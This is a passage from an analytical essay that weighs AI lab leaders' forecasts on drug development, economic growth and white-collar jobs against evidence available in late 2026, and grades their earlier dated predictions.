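| Time to test a drug | First drugs from powerful AI | Progress after 5 years, at the old rate | Progress after 10 years, at the old rate |
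|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | After 6.4 years | 5 years' worth | 42 years' worth |
| 3 years | After 3.4 years | 19 years' worth | 69 years' worth |
| 1 year | After 1.4 years | 37 years' worth | 87 years' worth |

If tests took six years, patients would get no extra drugs in the first five years and then a sudden, large increase. These figures are optimistic, because hospitals would need to find enough patients and doctors for ten times as many trials.

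The table also assumes that the drugs work at the first attempt. Three attempts, each based on the results of the last, would take about 19 years with six-year tests and just over four with one-year tests. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore requires either much faster trials or an AI that rarely needs a second attempt.

### Whether better drugs would pass trials faster

Amodei expects both, because he thinks AI will design drugs that work far better than most of today's. He thinks even the nine months regulators took to approve COVID vaccines was too long, and that two would arguably have been enough. He also hopes better animal and cell experiments, or simulations, will mean researchers need fewer attempts.

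Statistics support part of this argument. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients. A drug with five times the effect would need a trial of about 400 people instead of 10,000.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised this to 50%, five times as many would reach patients, but doctors would still have to recruit volunteers, give them the drug and wait to see its effects.

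Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can already predict unusually well which drugs will work, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But good candidates haven't been enough to attract heavy investment, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

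Amodei could answer that these drugs are still not good enough. Suppose 2% of untreated people break a bone each year, and a trial gives 1,000 people a drug and 1,000 a placebo. If the drug prevented 30% of fractures, about 14 people taking it would break a bone in the first year, compared with 20 in the placebo group, and that difference could easily be chance. If it prevented all fractures, nobody taking it would break a bone, and hardly anyone would doubt that it worked. So a powerful enough drug could shorten even this trial, if AI can find one.

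Safety testing is harder to speed up. Researchers must give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. If the harm takes two years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it. Patients with a deadly cancer may accept the risk of an undetected side effect, but healthy people taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's or slow ageing have much more to lose.

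Researchers can shorten some trials by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as bone density, instead of waiting for fractures. AI might help find such signs. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density for this purpose, and blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than a lack of scientific ability. She wants regulators to copy Australia, where most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs in about half the time American sites take.

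Progress would probably be uneven without such reforms. Companies prefer to work on diseases where they can get results quickly. A 2015 study found that blood cancers, for which American regulators usually accept early signs of benefit, attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. AI might therefore help cancer patients years before it produced a proven treatment for ageing, even if it were equally good at designing treatments for both.

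Amodei's other argument is that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools, drive most of the progress in biology. More such discoveries would help most before trials begin. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* accepts that such tools matter, but treats slow experiments and the complexity of living things as the main obstacles to inventing them. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Martin Borch Jensen, whose company Gordian Biotechnology develops treatments for diseases of ageing, similarly expects AI to get stuck on questions that need data researchers can't produce in bulk. For example, researchers still have to observe living animals to learn how several organs interact in a sick body.

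Teslo adds that an AI can't learn to predict the results of human trials reliably without much more data from human trials. Better models would therefore depend on the slow trials they are supposed to replace. Small early trials could provide much of this data, so she wants to make them easier to start.

The history of drug development is also a reason for caution. OpenAI notes in a paper on drug discovery that the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years. That is a 16-fold rise over 36 years, even though computers and gene sequencing improved enormously in that time. Amodei's virtual biologist would do much more of the work than those tools could, but most of the waiting in a trial is for patients' bodies and the institutions around them to respond.

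### AI-designed drugs so far

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, had not tested a drug in people by mid-November 2026. In October, 澎湃新闻 reported that the company planned to apply for its first trial and begin it by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, it reported positive laboratory results for cancer and immune diseases and said it was moving its first treatments "towards clinical trials". It has raised $7.7 billion in total, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

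Isomorphic Labs' software predicts how a possible drug will fit a protein and how tightly it will bind. In February, the company reported that the software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of such predictions. This should help chemists avoid making molecules that don't bind. But a drug can bind well to a protein and still fail because that protein has little to do with the disease, or because blocking it harms the patient.

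If Isomorphic started a trial in December 2026 and testing took six years, its first drug would reach patients at the end of 2032. Its first trials will therefore be better evidence about the company by 2031 than approvals will. The most useful early sign would be drugs from many AI companies succeeding well above the usual rate of 10%.

Other companies are further ahead. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, treats the most closely watched candidates as tests of whether AI improves drug development. One is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein the drug targets and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average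 of 20. The result is encouraging, but a trial this small and short can easily exaggerate a benefit.

In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising early signs.

If a drug found partly with machine learning counts as AI-designed, the strongest late-stage trial result is for zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two trials. Chemists found the drug using software that combined physics simulations with machine learning. This shows that computers can help find a drug that works, but people ran the project, so it is a poor test of what Amodei's virtual biologist could do.

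People also credit AI with more than it has done. Moderna's cancer vaccine was first tested in humans in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, yet many in Silicon Valley described it as an AI discovery when it made headlines. Machine learning played a part, as it does in most large biomedical projects, according to Transformer.

### Gains that need no new biology

AI can improve medicine sooner where treatments already exist. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a test in which the company's MAI-DxO system and a group of general physicians had to question the same simulated patients and order tests before naming the disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and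 the physicians 47%.

A general physician would normally send a baffling patient to a specialist, so the comparison on the hardest cases overstates the AI's advantage. The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary care, and the gap there is still large. But real patients forget symptoms and describe them badly. A trial in working hospitals would need to show that patients recover more often, which could take months instead of the years a new drug needs.

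AI has already passed this kind of practical test in weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's hurricane model now predicts three days ahead about as well as earlier models predicted two, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry (2026) found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, during the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the center's official forecasts at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the center did.

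AI models can learn from decades of weather records, and forecasters find out within days whether each prediction was right. But the atmosphere is chaotic, and Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. One extra day of warning is small compared with the other gains he predicts, but it gives a coastal city 50% more time to evacuate.

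## How fast AI would change jobs and economic growth

AI lab leaders also predict large changes in output and employment, which governments already measure. Better weather forecasts and proofs of old conjectures, by contrast, hardly affect economic statistics.

Amodei has suggested that AI might sustain economic growth of 10 to 20% a year, and that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. In 2025 he also suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In the American labour force of about 170 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people.

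### What the growth forecasts imply

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in the size of the economy within a few years. The table starts from an American economy of about $34 trillion.

| Annual growth | Rise in output over five years | Size of the economy after five years | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $37.5 trillion | Typical official and private forecasts |
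| 2.5% | 13% | $38.5 trillion | Median economist |
| 3.5% | 19% | $40.4 trillion | Median economist, if AI progress is rapid |
| 10% | 61% | $54.8 trillion | Amodei's lower figure |
| 20% | 149% | $84.6 trillion | Amodei's upper figure |

An economy growing at 10% a year would expand by 61% in five years, which would take 24 years at 2%. The difference would be obvious in the statistics, however much statisticians later revised them.

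The economists' figures come from Karger and colleagues' survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median growth forecast was 2.5% in every group. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to Amodei's powerful AI with capable robots added. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year and unemployment of 6%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 as 1% to 7%.

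The survey closed before most of the advances of 2026, so economists might now consider rapid progress much more likely. That alone would not bring their growth forecasts close to Amodei's, because they expect modest growth even if AI develops as he predicts. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

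Economists who doubted that AI would bring very fast growth pointed to the slow effects of earlier technologies and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This last reason is the weakest, because an economist in 1700 could have ruled out today's growth rates in the same way.

### Why economic models disagree

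In 2024 Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates, that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. His method roughly multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably do by the saving on that work. For example, if AI took over 5% of the economy's work within a decade and made it 14% cheaper, the gain would be 0.7%, or 0.07% a year.

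Acemoglu assumed modest AI in that estimate because he thought most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, or that AI could not yet do them reliably. Models have since become able to do far more, so his figure is a poor forecast for the next five years, though his method still works with larger inputs. Other economists used similar methods in 2024 but assumed wider use of AI, and they estimated gains of up to 1.3 percentage points a year.

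The highest estimates come from models in which AI can replace nearly all human labour. In one by Anton Korinek, productivity grows more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human workers.

The models differ so much mainly because they make different assumptions about the work AI can't do. Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is of little use without more of the other. Imagine an economy of 100 workers who make 100 products a day. Each product takes nine hours of desk work and one hour of hands-on work, so 90 people work at desks and 10 work with their hands. Now suppose AI does all the desk work for nothing:

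- If the desk workers cannot learn the hands-on work, the economy still makes 100 products a day, and 90 people have nothing to do.
- If they can all learn it, 100 people do hands-on work and the economy makes 1,000 products a day.
- If robots can do the hands-on work too, output depends on the number of machines. Machines that build more machines could then keep growth very high until energy or materials ran short.

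AI is equally good at desk work in all three cases. Annual growth also depends on how long retraining takes. A tenfold increase in output means growth of 26% a year if spread over 10 years, but less than 5% a year if spread over 50.

As in drug development, further progress in AI then helps less and less. If desk work had already become ten times cheaper, making it free would cut the remaining cost of each product by less than half.

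Real economies are more flexible than this example, because customers can switch to products that need less human work, such as a recorded course instead of a live class. Amodei also expects AI to speed up robotics, which would bring the economy closer to the third case. Growth of 10% within a few years would therefore require fast progress in robotics, or people changing jobs and buying habits much faster than they have in the past.

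### AI's effect on GDP so far

AI has clearly raised spending. American companies and investors are putting about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, into data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. But Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this investment has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices.

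Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how the economy would have differed if this investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above that trend. About three-quarters of the extra spending went to imports, which add to other countries' output rather than to US output. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing.

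His estimate is much smaller than a figure that circulated a year earlier. In October 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that Furman had removed technology investment from the growth figures and found almost no growth. This subtraction shows where growth was concentrated, but not how much the economy would have grown without AI, since interest rates would have been lower and people would have invested in other things.

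Neither number measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman believes it has started to, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves any effect out of his estimate. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but it can also rise because firms buy more equipment or use what they have more intensively. After adjusting for both, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found productivity growth of 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

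Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

These results are compatible with Amodei's growth forecast, which applies to a period after powerful AI arrives. But they show that building data centres alone could not produce growth of 10%. In Furman's model, the total gain by the end of 2028 is about 0.7% of GDP, even if spending on data centres keeps rising by another half a percent of GDP each year.

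### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That is 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

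The researchers think firms are hiring fewer people rather than laying people off. If 100 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year and it replaces only 60, its workforce shrinks by 4% without any layoffs. Existing staff may barely notice, but someone looking for a first job will find far fewer openings. Layoff and unemployment figures can therefore leave out much of the effect, especially if young people stay in education or take other work.

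Entry-level job advertisements give some support to the idea that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, this share hardly changed.

But the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. These explanations are more likely for at least the first part of the decline, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. The size of the shortfall also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

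The job losses that AI companies describe are much larger than the present shortfall, even if AI caused all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives a four-year period for that loss. One in five of today's white-collar jobs is about 6.4 million, more than four times the shortfall.

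### Young workers, AI and remote work

Economists have looked for clearer evidence by comparing occupations. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to track the employment of workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that AI could do or help with, employment in this age group fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In a later version of the study, the fall was 16% after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. There was little effect on older workers.

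Another 2025 study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, identified firms that were recruiting people to help them adopt generative AI. These firms ended up with fewer junior staff, mainly because they hired fewer, which fits Burning Glass's account.

Danish data suggest that AI isn't the main cause of the decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of who used AI to official employment records. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be largest where people use it. They also found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

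In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose that remote work explains much of the fall. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so experienced applicants become more attractive. The jobs people can do at home are also largely the ones AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so researchers who look only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it.

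They tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires, relative to occupations with low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

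This seriously challenges the exposure studies, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Two causes that affect nearly the same occupations are hard to separate, and a poor measure of AI exposure could make AI look less important than it is. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the measure would have to be implausibly bad to explain their result. More importantly, their data end in 2025, before AI agents could do most of what they can do now. They also studied only how hiring was divided between junior and senior workers, so their result doesn't rule out that AI reduced hiring of both.

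Together, the studies make it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but they don't establish by how much. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on people early in their careers. They describe the overall effects as small and mixed, and think most of the transition is still to come.

### A billion users and 41% of projects

AI already has a huge number of users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But those counts include people who ask only for a single recipe, and Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

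AI capabilities have changed faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

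The 41.3% score on the index is better evidence about jobs than a score on a mathematics test, because people paid for this work and it often has no single right answer. It also weakens the argument that AI is good only at tasks software can check. But it doesn't mean AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. Each project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, whereas an employee may have to work out what the client needs, coordinate with colleagues and deal with problems months later. The index also leaves out all physical work.

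The value of a partly reliable agent depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours. The agent tries all of them, and someone checks the results and redoes the 59 that aren't good enough. If checking takes one hour per project, the total falls from 1,000 hours of human work to 690. If checking takes four hours, the total is 990, so the agent saves only ten hours.

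Checking would matter much less if AI succeeded 90% of the time. With four hours of checking, the total would be 500 hours. Raising the success rate by about 50 percentage points would therefore increase the saving from 1% to 50%. Employment could therefore change little for years while AI improves, then change quickly once it is reliable enough.

Firms would still have to decide what to do with the time they saved. Kahn reported that Amodei distinguishes between doing the same work with fewer people and doing more with the same number, and says Anthropic may be able to steer some customers towards doing more. The effect on jobs depends partly on that choice and on whether people want to buy the extra output.

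### What would make Amodei right by 2030

Amodei's "could" rules nothing out, so his jobs forecast can be tested only if it means that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will probably go. For it to count as right by the end of 2030, the data would have to show that:

- The number of entry-level white-collar jobs is about half what it would have been without AI. A fall of 10 or 20% would be a serious problem for young workers, but a much smaller one than he predicted.
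- The fall is much larger in firms and occupations that adopted AI than in similar ones that did not, after allowing for remote work, interest rates and earlier overhiring.
- The work has gone to AI. If employers have simply renamed the jobs or moved them abroad, that shouldn't count.

Someone should define "entry-level" before the results are in. Lambert and Schindler count job advertisements that require no more than three years' experience, which would be a reasonable standard. Job titles would be a worse one because employers are changing what they require for entry-level roles, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'* If a job keeps its junior title but now requires five years' experience, new graduates no longer qualify for it.

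If a fifth of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs expected under the earlier trend were entry-level, half of those would be about 3.3 million jobs. That is more than twice the shortfall Burning Glass found across white-collar jobs at every level.

Losing 3.3 million entry-level jobs wouldn't necessarily push unemployment to 10%. Even if none of those workers found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by about two percentage points. For Amodei's unemployment forecast to come true, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers or cause a wider recession.

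The forecast could also look wrong until quite late and still come true. People usually leave entry-level jobs quickly, either for a promotion or to work elsewhere. If a firm has 100 such jobs and each person stays for two years, it has to hire 50 people a year. If it started hiring only 25, it would have 75 junior staff after one year and 50 after two, without laying anyone off. Employers could therefore halve their entry-level workforce by the end of 2030 even if they didn't cut hiring until the end of 2028. Hiring rates for people with little experience will show the change earlier than employment totals.

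## How the leaders' earlier forecasts turned out

Amodei's jobs forecast runs until 2030, but several of the lab leaders' earlier forecasts have already reached their deadlines. The leaders have done fairly well at predicting particular AI abilities, but badly when they predicted that AI would soon match people at everything or change how most companies work.

### What scoring requires

Nobody can score a forecast unless it specifies an event and a deadline. A probability helps too, because being wrong when 95% sure is a worse mistake than being wrong when 55% sure.

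The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In 2024, for example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. It didn't happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Less than eleven months after the deadline, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, but the Brier score doesn't depend on how close a forecast was on the date.

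McLau's forecast comes from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades old forecasts and records new ones. Taylor found that most of the graded forecasts about 2025 overestimated progress, but warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

Most lab leaders' statements can't be given a Brier score because the leaders use words such as "may" and "probably" instead of numbers. Amodei is a partial exception. In March 2025 he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields within two to four years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His forecast would score between 0.04 and 0.09 if this happened by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if it didn't.

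Even then, one score would be weak evidence of how well he forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. For now, the best anyone can do is check individual claims and look for patterns.

### Eight dated forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, around 2011: a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | End of 2028 | Open, and looking much better than it did | A single 50% forecast can't be proved wrong |
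| Musk, 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | AI was already better than people at some things |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents "may" "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed outside coding | "May" commits him to little |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed | He didn't say whose code |
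| Anthropic, March 2025: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 | Open, partly met | Stronger models may exist inside the company |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss | The definition is loose |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can work out "novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met | None serious |
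| Altman, October 2025: "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition | OpenAI graded itself |

These are some of the leaders' best-known forecasts, and people tend to remember the boldest ones, so the share that came true isn't a fair estimate of the leaders' overall accuracy.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote on his blog in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. That was before neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. He has kept to the forecast, and Taylor records him remarking in 2025 that it "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". A 50% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, but Legg's looks good so far, because it required him to expect an enormous improvement in AI, and most of that improvement has happened.

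### Ninety percent of the code

People have measured the outcome of Amodei's forecast about code. The most generous reading is that he meant code written at Anthropic. He was further off if he meant all the code in the world.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the forecast seven months after he made it. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might have been close to 90% if it included single-use scripts, though few people would count those as part of an engineer's output.

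By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". News stories repeated the first answer. Redwood objected to this more than to the missed deadline, and concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements about such figures.

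Later evidence conflicts. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said on social media in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. But in May Anthropic put the share at more than 80%. The company's published figure deserves more weight than one engineer's post, so AI was probably still writing less than 90% of Anthropic's code 14 months after the forecast.

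Redwood reads Amodei's "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance that AI would reach the predicted level within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42. Redwood had expected 9 to 15 months, which was closer but may also have been too soon.

In the same answer, Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI wrote essentially all the code. He was describing a possibility, though people often quote it as a firm prediction. If the figure for May is right, AI was not yet writing essentially all the code across Anthropic by March 2026.

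Still, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who expected it to stay below 20% would have made a much larger error than Amodei did. He was right about the direction and rough size of the change, but he expected it to take six months and it took at least 14.

### Agents, discoveries and the research intern

Altman's forecast about agents is the clearest failure among the social predictions whose dates have passed. Newport argues that no other kind of work got anything comparable to the coding agents programmers had in 2025. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

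Altman was roughly right about coding, where agents started to change what companies produced. He may also have been only a year or so early about other computer work, since GPT-6 Astra operates ordinary software far better than ChatGPT Agent did. But he was predicting an effect on companies, and most American firms were still using AI lightly in 2026.

His forecast about novel insights was much more accurate. AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in October and November 2026, and experts found ideas in the proofs that they hadn't expected. These ideas count as novel insights even without a generous definition of the term.

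OpenAI was too cautious about when AI would make significant discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 2025 the company wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries", and said it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In those two fields, significant discoveries came more than a year early. Lab leaders therefore don't always expect progress too soon, although OpenAI could still be right about the date for other sciences.

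OpenAI's goal of creating an automated research intern is harder to judge. Altman announced it in a livestream in October 2025, using the word "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

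OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's finding that the best models can complete some week-long tasks makes it believable that such a system exists. But many supervisors expect a human intern to do more than well-defined tasks, and OpenAI published its definition at the same time as it announced that it had met the goal. The result would be much more convincing if the company had written down a test in October 2025 and asked an outside group to run it.

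OpenAI's next deadline is March 2028, by which it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company could avoid the same problem by publishing a test now for whether a system meets that goal.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk has been the least accurate of the four leaders. In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably overtake any single human in 2025. Taylor grades this prediction "mostly false" but notes that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven.

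In 2025 he predicted "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything". He said, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." Taken literally, "for sure" means a probability of 100%, so if he is wrong, his Brier score would be 1, the worst possible.

By "at anything", Musk surely meant "at everything". The best AI agent still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and that would have to change by December 31 for his forecast to come true. If he meant only "at least one thing", machines met that standard long ago in chess. His forecast of AGI in 2026, which didn't define AGI, is more likely to be called correct.

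Musk has made the same kind of error about physical machines. In 2019 he expected Tesla to have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025. He tends to be right that something is possible but misjudge the timing by years, so his dates are very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

Like Musk, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted unlimited abilities by the end of 2026. Taylor records that in 2025 he expected that AI would by then be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons". The best models' time horizons have reached about a working week.

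### Powerful AI, property by property

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters more than any other in the table because many of Amodei's predictions depend on it. The deadline is close, and the definition is detailed enough to check part by part. The table below compares the best models of December 2026 with the properties Amodei listed in 2024.

| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
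| Proves unsolved theorems | Met | The Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and others |
| Builds difficult software from scratch | Partly met | Models complete about half of software tasks that take a person a working week |
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Not met | Strong evidence only in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| Does whatever a person can do remotely | Partly met | 41.3% of freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional |
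| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would | Partly met | About a week at 50% success, and much less at higher reliability |
| Operates robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Partly met | Agents can write and run control software, but still depend on people for most experiments |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Met | Models write that fast, and companies already serve over a billion users |

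The forecast in the second row could arguably be marked "met". Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded, and most of these tasks were parts of existing projects.

The last row depends on a rough calculation. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users kept a model busy for ten minutes a week, about 1.2 million copies would be running at any moment. Many would be smaller models than Astra. Agents are only several times faster than people on whole tasks, but Amodei's definition is about how fast a model reads and acts.

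The table leaves out one of Amodei's examples, extremely good novels. Critics disagree about which human novels are extremely good, so there is no obvious way to settle whether AI can write one.

The third row is the most important, because millions of fast copies are a "country of geniuses" only if each copy is a genius. Calling a model a genius no longer seems far-fetched in mathematics. But in AI research, reviewers firmly rejected two papers by an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and a model that can't yet produce an acceptable conference paper is not doing Nobel-level work. Newer models may do better. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

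Anthropic's March 2025 forecast used almost the same definition, including intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel laureates "across most disciplines". If "early 2027" ends in March, less than four months remain. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate would grow to about two weeks by then. Models could therefore be able to work for weeks by the forecast date, but they probably won't have Nobel-level ability in most disciplines.

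Anthropic's decision to slow down wouldn't do much to excuse a failed forecast. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait before the company uses new models for research, which together add at most two months for the next model.

Even so, a near miss would be respectable. When Anthropic made the forecast, its best model could handle software tasks of about an hour and a half, and the company predicted that two years later a system would be able to work for weeks and rival the best scientists. If such a system arrives in 2028 instead, the forecast will have been off by about a year, far less than forecasts that it would take decades.

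### How the dates have moved

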